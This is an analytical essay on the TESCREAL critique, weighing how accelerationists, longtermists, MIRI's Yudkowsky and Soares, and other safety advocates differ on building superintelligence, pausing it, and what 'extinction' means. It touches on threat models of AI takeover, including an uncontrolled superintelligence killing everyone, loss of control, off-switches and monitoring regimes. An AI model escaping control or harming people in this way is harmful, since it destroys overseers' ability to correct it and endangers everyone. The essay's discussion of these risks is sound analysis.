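The evidence that longtermists want to change human nature is a little weaker than Torres suggests. Ord thinks that keeping humanity in its present form forever could "squander our legacy". Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. Both object to ruling out change forever, which is compatible with leaving most people as they are for centuries. But neither is attached to the present human body for its own sake, and Torres is right that Verdon misreads longtermists when he accuses them of that attachment.

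An e/acc enthusiast also sees this continuity. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes looking for reasons not to adopt the label and finding none, since the movement is "really about all the things we used to discuss" on the extropian mailing lists, including mind uploading and space. This is strong evidence about e/acc's ancestry. Yudkowsky was discussing the same things on the same lists.

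### Whether successors should share human values

The visions differ in the last row of the table. The e/acc notes express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and longtermists could mostly say the same. Verdon and Bostrom also both think a universe of unconscious machines would be terrible, but Verdon isn't worried, because he assumes that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough and that unconscious minds would lose the competition to conscious ones. Bostrom thinks people could build unconscious successors by mistake. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, thought the main difference between the camps was whether one believes in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets".

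Yudkowsky doesn't think consciousness would be enough to make a future worthwhile. In "Value is Fragile", a 2009 essay, he argued that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. Those values include friendship, humour and the wish not to do the same pleasant thing forever, and he sees no reason why a mind with other origins would develop them.

Suppose that in 300 years conscious machines fill the galaxy and no humans are left. The machines are superb at competing, trading and using energy, but they care about nothing that any human ever cared about. This is a success by the standard of the e/acc notes, because civilisation has grown and consciousness has spread. Verdon might object to that description, and his group also says it wants human flourishing. By Yudkowsky's standard, this future is about as bad as a dead universe. Palladium's *Make Yourself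 Human Again* (2023) argues that anybody who takes AGI seriously must read e/acc as a plan to speed up the replacement of humans by machines.

Andreessen would presumably hate the machine galaxy too. He writes that people "will always be the masters of technology" and that "all the machines work for us". On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky than to his own patron saint, though Yudkowsky thinks the companies are about to lose control of the technology and Andreessen thinks nobody can. Torres's inch on the map is about the right distance between Andreessen's hopes and Yudkowsky's, but it is much too small for Verdon's and Yudkowsky's, because Verdon would celebrate an outcome that Yudkowsky is trying to prevent.

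### The quarrel among transhumanists

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tested how much the shared vision matters, because veteran transhumanists had to decide whether to side with an old colleague. Torres responded to the book in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accusing the two men of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind a concern for safety. According to a transhumanist's review, Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), some of that agenda appears in a footnote, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that life from Earth, including superhuman machine minds, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". "Hiding" is a strong word for a published statement, though a footnote is an odd place to state one's hopes for the universe.

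This common ground did not win the reviewer over. He missed the teenage Yudkowsky, whose only question about the singularity was "How do we get there as fast as possible?" He even agrees with the book that nobody can solve the alignment problem, since people can't impose their wishes on beings much cleverer than themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build such beings, while the reviewer thinks people should build them anyway and regard them as grandchildren. Their disagreement is partly factual. The reviewer expects a superintelligence to have broader interests than ours, with room for compassion, and he doesn't want people to die suddenly any more than Yudkowsky does. The rest of the disagreement is about what he is willing to accept, since he thinks something smarter will eventually replace humanity and calls making it "our cosmic destiny and duty".

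Ben Goertzel, the cosmist who gave AGI its name, has argued with Yudkowsky for longer than almost anyone. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited a New York AI company in 2000 to persuade its staff to slow down, and showed them a programming language he was designing for building AGI. Goertzel later became head of research at Yudkowsky's institute and left on friendly terms, still disagreeing about fundamentals. He mainly objects to the idea that an AGI would be like a mind picked at random from all possible minds. He says that people will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values, and that in practice intelligence and compassion tend to grow together, as they did from reptiles to mammals to humans. He wants thousands of groups to develop AGI in the open. He also complains that predictions of doom distract people from bias,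 military AI and mass unemployment, so at least one person inside the TESCREAL bundle shares its critics' complaint about distraction.

The argument about mammals is not very reassuring, since mammals evolved compassion while raising young and living in groups, and an AI's training need not resemble either. But it is about what AGI will be like, and it comes from someone who shares Yudkowsky's history and many of his hopes. Mindplex is a spin-off of SingularityNET, the AI network Goertzel founded, so the two reviews are not independent evidence of a wide split.

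In January 2026, Max More, the artist and theorist Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky, all longtime members of the extropian circle, debated online. More stressed the danger of not building AGI, because ageing is killing everyone alive and AGI might help to stop it. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. "We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the others. "We're not aligned." Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event as part of a growing tension between "doomers" and "transhumanists", as if Yudkowsky were no longer a transhumanist.

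Other transhumanists combine caution with utopian hope. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that enhancement and space travel would be meaningless if humanity disappeared, and says this is why some transhumanists began to study extinction. David Wood, who runs London Futurists, has asked on his dw2blog how regulation could help people reach "sustainable superabundance" safely. These examples support Torres's critique because they show caution growing out of the utopian hope rather than replacing it.

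### Safety advocates with no such vision

Many people want to stop superintelligence but have no ambition to settle space. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing it until certain conditions hold. According to Hardin (2026), the first signatories included the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. These four are unlikely to share a vision of a posthuman utopia. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, said that to get the most out of AI, there was "simply no need" for superintelligence. In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence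 until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Concern for survival can also be reason enough to oppose building more powerful AI. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an AI researcher who expects humanity to lose control, perhaps gradually, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. Without relying on any premise about mind uploading or space colonization, he argues that preparing society for AI in other ways is useless if everyone is dead.

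These people refute the broader version of the critique, in which safety advocates as a group share the accelerationists' goal, but not what Torres wrote about longtermists. Torres could reply that a coalition's famous signatories matter less than the people who organise it and write its arguments. Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has indeed written hopefully about a cosmic future for life. But a coalition that needs the support of Bannon's listeners and Robinson's admirers can't easily use its influence to promote mind uploading.

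### Sharing premises without sharing a policy

Brennan, who values the acronym for exposing shared assumptions, names several that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both make: that human minds aren't special or unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will strongly influence its course, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who heard about American politics would be struck that both parties believe citizens should choose their leaders by voting, people may criticise those in charge, and the same laws should apply to everyone. Someone explaining this to the peasant would need the term "liberal democracy", which Americans seldom need when they argue with each other. TESCREAL can similarly help outsiders who come across an argument about AI understand what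 the two sides share.

The analogy supports much of Torres's view, because the two groups do share premises. It also shows why sharing them doesn't make the dispute shallow. The peasant would be right that both parties believe in elections, but someone who is about to lose their health insurance still has good reason to care which party wins. Torres says that accelerationists and effective altruists seem to occupy the same spot if you take five steps back from the map. Most similar positions look the same from far enough away, and how much detail is useful depends on the question. A critic who thinks the whole idea of a posthuman future is a mistake needs the broad view, but a legislator deciding whether to allow the next training run needs to know where the two groups disagree.

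People who share a goal can also disagree violently about how to reach it. In December 1921 Irish negotiators signed a treaty with Britain that gave most of Ireland self-government under the Crown. Michael Collins, who signed it, and the republicans who rejected it both broadly wanted an independent Irish republic. Collins thought the treaty would give Ireland the freedom to win full freedom later. His opponents thought that accepting it, along with its oath of fidelity to the king, betrayed the republic they had already declared. The civil war that followed killed about 1,500 people, including Collins, even though an official in London could have said that the two sides barely differed.

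The shared goal did matter in the long run. Politicians from the losing side of the Irish Civil War won power by election in 1932 and removed the oath, and Ireland became a republic in 1949 under a government led by the other side. Torres would be right to focus on the shared goal rather than the present dispute if people could survive their mistakes with AI as Ireland survived its own. Yudkowsky's whole case is that a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to correct it. If he is right, the choice of means also determines whether anyone reaches the goal.

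Torres writes that if the two camps got over their disagreement about risk, they would be "lovers holding hands". This may well be true of Yudkowsky and Andreessen. If someone convinced Yudkowsky that an AGI was safe and would carry human values forward, he would probably want to build it. If someone convinced Andreessen that it would kill everybody, he would presumably want to stop, since he wants there to be 50 billion people. Verdon's goals are harder to match with anyone else's, because the principles in his notes give him no clear reason to slow down even if evidence showed that AGI would replace people with conscious but alien minds. Gebru would not come to agree with Yudkowsky and Andreessen even if AGI turned out to be safe, since she doubts that anyone should want one machine for everything.

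People who support the same policy don't necessarily want the same future, and vice versa. Bannon and Yudkowsky can support the same prohibition with almost nothing else in common, while Andreessen and Ord could agree about humanity's future in space and still take opposite sides on every AI bill. Even people who share both the hope for that future and the fear of AI disagree about what to do. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Tegmark as saying that the community has split and that one camp wants to race to superintelligence "safely". The person who posted it thinks that camp has most of effective altruism's money and influence, and so hardly identifies as an effective altruist any more.

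Sharing a long-term goal matters most to allies who are planning for what comes after a delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Someone who never wants it built could campaign with the group until then, but would need to know what the group plans to do afterward.

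## What safety advocates say about eventually building superintelligence

Torres thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares kept their long-term plans for superintelligence out of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an October 2025 review for Truthdig, Torres wrote that the two men talk as if nobody should ever build artificial superintelligence (ASI), but really "want to build ASI as quickly as possible" and just don't think people are ready yet. Torres's best evidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, where Soares is president. In a 2024 footnote, MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic".

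Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that people should stop trying to build one, though Torres doubts that anyone is close. Torres disagrees with them about what should happen later. Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem is solvable in principle, while Torres sides with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a self-improving system to a perpetual motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, and would want one even if control were possible, because they expect the people in control to use superintelligence to replace our species with posthumans.

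### The footnote

The footnote comes from *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which Gretta Duleba, the institute's communications manager, published on 29 May 2024. It is a plan for persuading politicians and the public, though Torres calls it a report. Duleba writes that MIRI wants to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes nothing less will save humanity. Until those powers agree, she asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the rules and technical controls needed to halt dangerous AI work quickly.

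In the footnote to the heading "The Objective: Shut it Down", she adds that MIRI still thinks never building such systems would "squander a great deal of potential", and that it wants humanity to build them, but "only once we know how to do so safely".

Torres quotes the whole footnote accurately. Anyone who reads "Shut it Down" might conclude that MIRI opposes smarter-than-human machines forever, and the footnote's position on the page makes it fairly clear that Duleba was correcting that impression. It is the first of only two footnotes on a short public web page, so MIRI was not hiding it. But the page mostly interests MIRI's supporters and possible recruits, and few casual buyers of the book will have seen it.

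### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky once fitted Torres's description well. Konstantinou quotes him declaring in 1998, when he was a teenager, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He admitted he had no idea whether superintelligent machines would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, but said he would side with the machines if he had to choose. According to Torres, he also said in the early 2000s that his team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

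In a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he had once seen no reason to wait to build superintelligence. He had thought that if anything was really worth doing, a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what it was and do it, and if nothing was worth doing, nobody had anything to lose. He had since come to believe that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still not care about what is worth doing, in which case the argument fails.

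Collier notes in *More Was Possible* that Eliezer Yudkowsky's original aim for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was to build a superintelligence. In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his long study of how to design an AI with benevolent goals. By then he no longer expected intelligence to produce benevolence automatically, but he still meant to build a superintelligence and didn't change his mind about that until much later.

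*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* says the institute spent most of two decades working on how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. MIRI began to scale back this research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023. By then it had concluded that alignment research everywhere was going far too slowly, and that only an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research was likely to prevent disaster.

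Yudkowsky and Soares kept the original hope. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), both think humanity shouldn't attempt to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would first have people enhance their minds, for instance by uploading them to computers, and then let these smarter "(trans)humans" work on it.

Torres is right that Yudkowsky has wanted superintelligence to be built since his youth and still does. But in 1998 he wanted it regardless of what it did to people, a view close to the one in Verdon's notes on effective accelerationism. He has spent most of his life since then arguing against that view, so his early writing is a poor guide to how soon he wants superintelligence built today.

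### Bostrom and the price of waiting

Bostrom gave the most influential theoretical account of the hope for superintelligence. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he described disasters he called "crunches", in which people survive but never develop into posthumans. One of his examples is a misguided world government that stops technological progress. By this definition, if people could not become posthuman without superintelligence, a permanent ban on it might be an existential catastrophe. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares "would no doubt" say the same about never building it.

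Bostrom need not want superintelligence quickly, because he argued in a 2003 essay, "Astronomical Waste", that safety matters far more than speed if future lives count as much as present ones. Suppose a good future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Starting it ten million years late would lose 1% of its value, while raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point would gain at least as much. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

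People who count only those alive today have more reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence could save all of them, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points to save lives overall. By the same crude arithmetic, a 30-year delay would have to reduce it by more than 20 points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could not expect a reduction that large, but Soares, who according to Konstantinou puts it above 95%, could.

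*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives other examples of longtermist patience. Ord has argued for a "long reflection" before humanity begins ambitious and irreversible technological projects, including AGI, and MacAskill has suggested that it might last "a million years". These remarks are poor evidence that longtermism makes people impatient. They describe an ideal, though, and someone who holds it could still help an AI company train its next model, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise reach AGI first.

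### What the book and its website disclose

Torres says that most readers will take the book's title literally, but that it really means everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future. The book's text is more precise than its title. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's central claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding. According to page references in a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, this sentence is on page 7, and on page 9 Yudkowsky and Soares describe their subject as what happens if somebody builds superintelligence "anytime soon".

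The warning is therefore conditional, as readers learn by page 9. The condition concerns the methods used more than the date, since on this view a superintelligence built in 2100 with today's methods would be just as deadly. But it only describes the circumstances in which superintelligence would be dangerous, and a person could accept it while hoping that nobody ever builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares state their own hopes much more plainly in the book's free online supplement.

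In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and that they both "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures". Yudkowsky adds that he was an accelerationist for several years. Smarter-than-human minds might also include those of genetically enhanced people, but in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they say specifically that humanity "should build artificial superintelligence someday".

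In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they also explain why they want the ban to end. They predict that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that somebody would get around the ban. They think keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and would be a poor choice even if it didn't. They want their descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

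Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred solution is to make people smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of knowing how to make gold from actually knowing how. This confusion is tolerable in ordinary science because experiments eventually expose mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again, so they want researchers who can tell in advance whether a plan will work. They guess that this would require people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. Such people would have human emotions and motives, whereas an AI might not.

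Yudkowsky and Soares imagine giving "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" years or decades to solve the alignment problem. If the engineering has to be done on embryos, the first members would also need about 20 years to grow up. A separate page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites biotech researchers, founders, investors and policymakers to help. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several routes, but they are unsure whether it would work.

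If present experts can't recognise a correct solution to the alignment problem, they can't tell whether the team of geniuses has found one, so everyone outside the team would have to trust it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. They recommend choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution, though most governments don't know how to design one.

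This plan supports the word "eugenics" in Torres's headline better than the MIRI footnote does, but Torres's review does not discuss it. The plan would involve selecting or altering people for intelligence, possibly before birth, so that they could do a job others had chosen for them. Unlike first-wave eugenics, it would not stop anyone from having children.

MIRI's position hasn't changed since the book came out. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point.

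### Company leaders, and people who want it never to exist

The phrase "as quickly as possible" fits the leaders of the AI companies much better. Konstantinou notes that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all signed the 2023 statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. All three kept building AI, and Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its attention to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Amodei has predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

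Some of these leaders might prefer everyone to go more slowly. Amodei could think that the world would be safer if nobody trained a larger model for ten years, but that if Anthropic alone stopped, it would only help its rivals. His company still helps bring superintelligence closer, and he knows it. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind unintentionally. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they now look back on MIRI's part in such events with "ambivalence or regret".

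At the other extreme, some people want nobody ever to build superintelligence. Torres is one of them, and the protest group Stop AI campaigns for a permanent ban. Some supporters of a ban, such as Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, make a case that does not depend on the distant future. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argues for a treaty on the grounds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

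MIRI's views also differ from those of the researchers between these extremes. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, calls the institute increasingly isolated. She writes that most people who work on AI safety expect future systems to resemble present ones closely enough that researchers can do useful work now, with an acceptably low risk of disaster. They think MIRI's proposed restrictions on computer chips would be impossible to carry out and would wreck the economy. Many of them would therefore let AI development continue for longer than Yudkowsky would, which makes MIRI an odd example if Torres wanted to show that safety advocates are in a hurry.

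### Three meanings of "wants superintelligence"

To say that someone wants superintelligence can mean at least three things:

- They would rather have a safe superintelligence than none at all.
- They would build one, or have others build one, if certain conditions were met.
- They are trying to make it arrive sooner.

A safety advocate might think the world would be better with a safe superintelligence and still refuse to let anybody try to build one, because they don't trust anyone to judge whether it is safe. They might also be willing to build one under the right conditions but do nothing to bring those conditions about.

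People who rank the outcomes in the same order can still want opposite things done now if they disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a safe superintelligence has a value of 100, no superintelligence a value of 0, and a catastrophe a value of −100. If the chance of catastrophe is q, the expected value of building it is 100(1 − q) − 100q, or 100 − 200q. Someone who puts q at 1%, as an accelerationist might, gets 98 and wants to build it. Someone who puts q at 95% gets −90 and wants to prevent it. If decades of research cut the second person's estimate to 5%, the expected value would rise to 90 and they would want to build it too. Torres prefers no superintelligence even to a safe one, so lowering q would not change their mind.

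The record supports different meanings for different people:

| | Prefers a safe one to none | Would build it under some condition | Tries to make it arrive sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 1998 | Wanted it even if it might not be safe for humans | Set no safety condition | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares now | Yes | Yes, when people know how to do it safely | No, they campaign to stop the work |
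| Bostrom | Yes | Yes, if it is aligned | Argued in 2003 that safety matters more than speed |
| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Yes | Already working towards it | Yes, in effect |
| Torres and Stop AI | No | No | No |

The footnote and the supplement establish the first two meanings beyond reasonable doubt for Yudkowsky and Soares. Both men say that they want humanity to build superintelligence, and they state their condition for doing so. These direct statements are much better evidence than most of what critics use against the seven ideologies, because nobody has to infer the two men's views from their friends or donors.

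The quotations do not establish the third meaning. The footnote that Torres cites includes the condition "only once we know how to do so safely". The authors also want a halt "for the foreseeable future", and they would make it illegal to publish research that makes AI more powerful or efficient. They urge people who want cures for disease to give "as wide a berth as possible" to anything that could bring superintelligence even slightly closer. They may want superintelligence eventually, but these proposals are hard to reconcile with wanting it as quickly as possible.

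Torres's phrase can be read more charitably, as a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want no more delay than safety requires. People who ask for something "as soon as possible" usually mean as soon as it can be done properly, and Torres immediately adds that the two men don't think humanity is ready. There is some evidence for the claim on this reading. MIRI spent about 20 years trying to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and the book's website now has a call for people to help make researchers smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares would clearly like their condition to be met one day, and they are working toward it.

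But if "as quickly as possible" means only this, the phrase doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky from people who would wait a century. It also hides his disagreement with Altman, who thinks his company can make superintelligence safe while developing it, whereas Yudkowsky is asking governments to close data centres.

The condition's practical effect depends on how hard it is to meet. Yudkowsky's condition is that people be able to get superintelligence right on the first attempt, which he thinks nobody alive can do. If this turns out to be impossible, his position amounts to a permanent ban, whatever he hopes for. Kraus thinks alignment may be easier than the book allows, and that AI systems may themselves speed up the research. If so, Yudkowsky's condition could be met much sooner, though he might be slower than most people to accept that it had been.

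### The charge of concealment

Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of dishonesty as well as of having the wrong goal. Torres says the two carefully avoid telling readers about the worldview behind their warning and use words like "humanity" in an unusual sense. Torres supports the second point with remarks Yudkowsky has made in interviews about replacing humans with better beings. Whether Yudkowsky and Soares disclose that they want superintelligence built is a separate question.

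They disclose this in a free supplement that anyone can read without buying the book. One of its questions for chapter 13 is "Can a monitoring regime last forever?", and the answer is "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." The next page, on making humans smarter, is the second-longest of the 14 answers, at nine minutes. The same website also advertises for biotech investors, which people hiding a transhumanist agenda would be unlikely to do.

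But the authors did decide to put less in the book than on the website. In the 2024 strategy, Duleba planned a short, powerful book for general audiences and an online reference for the "nuance and complexity" that the book would have to leave out. Any popular book leaves things out, but in the same document she criticised other organisations for watering down their message in public and said that MIRI was "simply telling the truth as we know it". Given that claim, a critic can fairly ask why MIRI's hopes for posthumanity are easier to find on the website than in the bestseller.

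In *Keep the Coalition Large*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a campaign against superintelligence will fail if its supporters first have to agree about AI art, drones or anything else, and write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity". They apply this rule to their own views too, offering to work with people who reject human enhancement and to have that argument later. They also say that their hopes for other kinds of minds don't seem important to their book's main argument. Konstantinou dislikes their transhumanism but still takes their warning seriously. He writes that they "downplay their transhumanist commitments" in order to build a coalition, which is fairer than saying they hide them.

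Readers may need to know about these commitments for some decisions, but not to decide whether AI development should stop now. The case for stopping depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's hopes for a future among the stars don't change that likelihood. Similarly, suppose engineers ask a town to close a nuclear plant with a cracked reactor, and also hope to build a better reactor on the site one day. Residents can check the crack without knowing about that hope, and the hope is no reason to keep the cracked reactor running.

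If anything, those dreams make his warning a little more credible. He wanted superintelligence more than almost anyone, but concluded that building it would be a disaster. People usually give more weight to testimony that goes against the witness's hopes. That matters less in his case because he has been giving the warning for more than 20 years and his reputation now depends on it.

A ban on superintelligence needs rules about when it can end and who decides, and governments may have to choose what research to fund in the meantime. Someone who wants a pause until enhanced humans solve alignment will give different advice on these questions from someone who wants superintelligence never to exist. Yudkowsky and Soares's offer to argue about enhancement after the immediate danger has passed doesn't fully address this, because governments would already have agreed on the terms by then. A legislator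 who relies on their advice about those terms should know what long-term future they hope for.

There is no well-known direct reply to Torres's review from Yudkowsky, Soares or MIRI. Much of the supplement reads like an answer to the review, but they wrote it for other critics, including accelerationists who thought that anyone against building superintelligence now must want humanity to stay on one planet forever. They had to insist to those critics that they did want superintelligence eventually.

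## What each side means by human extinction

Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of misleading readers with the word "extinction". Most readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will assume that the two men want our species to survive. Torres thinks they would be content for it to end if suitable posthumans took its place. If Torres is right, people who sign the same statement against human extinction may be trying to prevent different things.

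### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Twelve days after Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and others signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Torres (2023) distinguished terminal extinction from final extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Terminal extinction happens if Homo sapiens dies out forever, as the dodo did. Final extinction happens if Homo sapiens also leaves no successors. If genetic engineers created a posthuman species and the last ordinary humans later died, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

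Torres's essay also describes normative extinction, in which our successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. An AI that kills everyone to make paperclips is a successor of a sort, so it would not cause final extinction. But most of the people Torres criticises think a universe without conscious beings has no value, and would consider this outcome as bad as leaving no successors.

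In the Truthdig review of the 2025 book, Torres dropped the third category and wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to care only about final extinction. By Torres's own definitions this can't be right, because the AI that the two men fear would outlive humanity. In the more accurate 2023 version of the charge, these people fear both having no successors and having worthless ones, but would not much mind the end of Homo sapiens if the successors were good enough.

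### Who counts as "humanity"

Several leading longtermists define "humanity" broadly. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom used it to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that a superintelligence would be intelligent and would come from Earth, so "humanity" in this sense could survive even if every human being were killed. Bostrom also counts the permanent loss of a desirable future as an existential catastrophe, which would include a takeover by a worthless machine. But the death of every Homo sapiens is not enough on its own to meet his definition.

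The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to mean both Homo sapiens and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", including non-biological ones. A paperclip-making AI would probably not qualify. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, his term "humanity" should include them.

Torres calls such definitions a linguistic trick, but the writers state them openly in their papers, and someone writing about the next billion years needs a word for whoever is around then. There is also no standard usage to depart from. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher who works on extinction, finds in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways without any clear agreement. Torres has a better case about public statements. The 2023 statement was 22 words long and defined no terms, and a newspaper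 reader would naturally have taken "extinction" to mean the end of Homo sapiens.

### The argument that our species dies out either way

Torres uses the distinction to argue that safety advocates like Yudkowsky offer no real escape from extinction:

1. A superintelligence that people cannot control would probably kill everyone.
2. A superintelligence that people can control would bring about a posthuman world.
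3. Homo sapiens would not survive in a posthuman world.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence, our species will die out.

Yudkowsky accepts the first step, but the second step depends on who controls the machine. He might ask it for a posthuman world, but a government might ask it to keep its citizens exactly as they are and in charge of the machine.

The third step is the hardest to defend. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) writes that our species "would likely not survive" in a world ruled by posthumans, but gives no argument for this. In 2023, Torres was less certain and allowed that posthumans might coexist with "legacy humans", perhaps keeping them in pens like sheep or at home like dogs.

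Competition for resources is one reason to expect the worst. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that the resources that keep humans alive might one day do more good sustaining artificial creatures with better lives. But keeping ordinary humans alive would take only a tiny share of the resources available. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that captured all the rest could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 interview that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, but he worries that making an AI care a little is as hard as making it care completely. If he is right, an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill people because it did not care about them at all, whereas posthumans who cared even slightly would have little reason to. Torres could reply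 that human beings care about each other more than slightly, yet have often driven their neighbours off land they did not need.

People might also disappear by choosing to become something else, but nearly everyone would have to make that choice. Torres cites estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself, which range from 150 people to 40,000. The Amish, who have rejected much modern technology, number about 400,000 in North America and are growing. *Unpicking Extinction*, a forum post about accelerationism, quotes one vision of the future in which our descendants raise to their own level "all those and only those humans who request to be uplifted". In such a world, a few communities that made no such request would be enough to prevent terminal extinction. These hold-outs might be poor and powerless by the standards of their neighbours, and their children might leave. The third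 step could therefore happen in a posthuman world, but Torres's argument requires it to be close to certain.

### What Yudkowsky said about replacement

Torres's evidence that Yudkowsky would accept the end of our species consists mostly of three remarks. He made the mildest to the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in the podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (MLST, 2024). "It's not that I'm concerned about being replaced by a better organism," Yudkowsky said. He was concerned "that the organism won't be better". This is good evidence that he does not value Homo sapiens simply for being Homo sapiens, but it does not mean he would let the better organism kill anyone, just as most parents expect their children to replace them but would object to being killed by them.

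Yudkowsky's second remark is harder to excuse. He made it on *The Trajectory*, the podcast of Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants people to create posthuman intelligence. Yudkowsky said he "would ultimately make that trade-off" if "sacrificing all of humanity" was the only way to produce godlike superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, and was certain to work. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quoted the sentence in July without qualification. In the October review, Torres added that Yudkowsky denies that people face this trade-off, but also wrote that he would "happily" make it, a word Yudkowsky did not use.

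The conditions matter because Yudkowsky thinks neither holds. He thinks building a superintelligence now would sacrifice humanity and get nothing good in return. The title of Faggella's episode, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, refers to Yudkowsky's preferred plan, in which people first make themselves smarter. But his answer to the question was still that a good enough civilisation of machines would be worth the lives of everyone on Earth, and many people who support his campaign would be horrified to hear it.

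The third remark comes from a question session that followed Yudkowsky's appearance on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, in early 2023. *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* has the whole answer. A host asked him to suppose that humanity was still alive in 100 years, coexisting with a superintelligence, and explain how that had happened. Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence", which he thought came from a bad analogy with humans and cows. He said that if there was a "glorious transhumanist future", he expected that somebody had solved alignment. Torres does not quote his further prediction that if any humans were alive, the superintelligences were "being quite nice to them".

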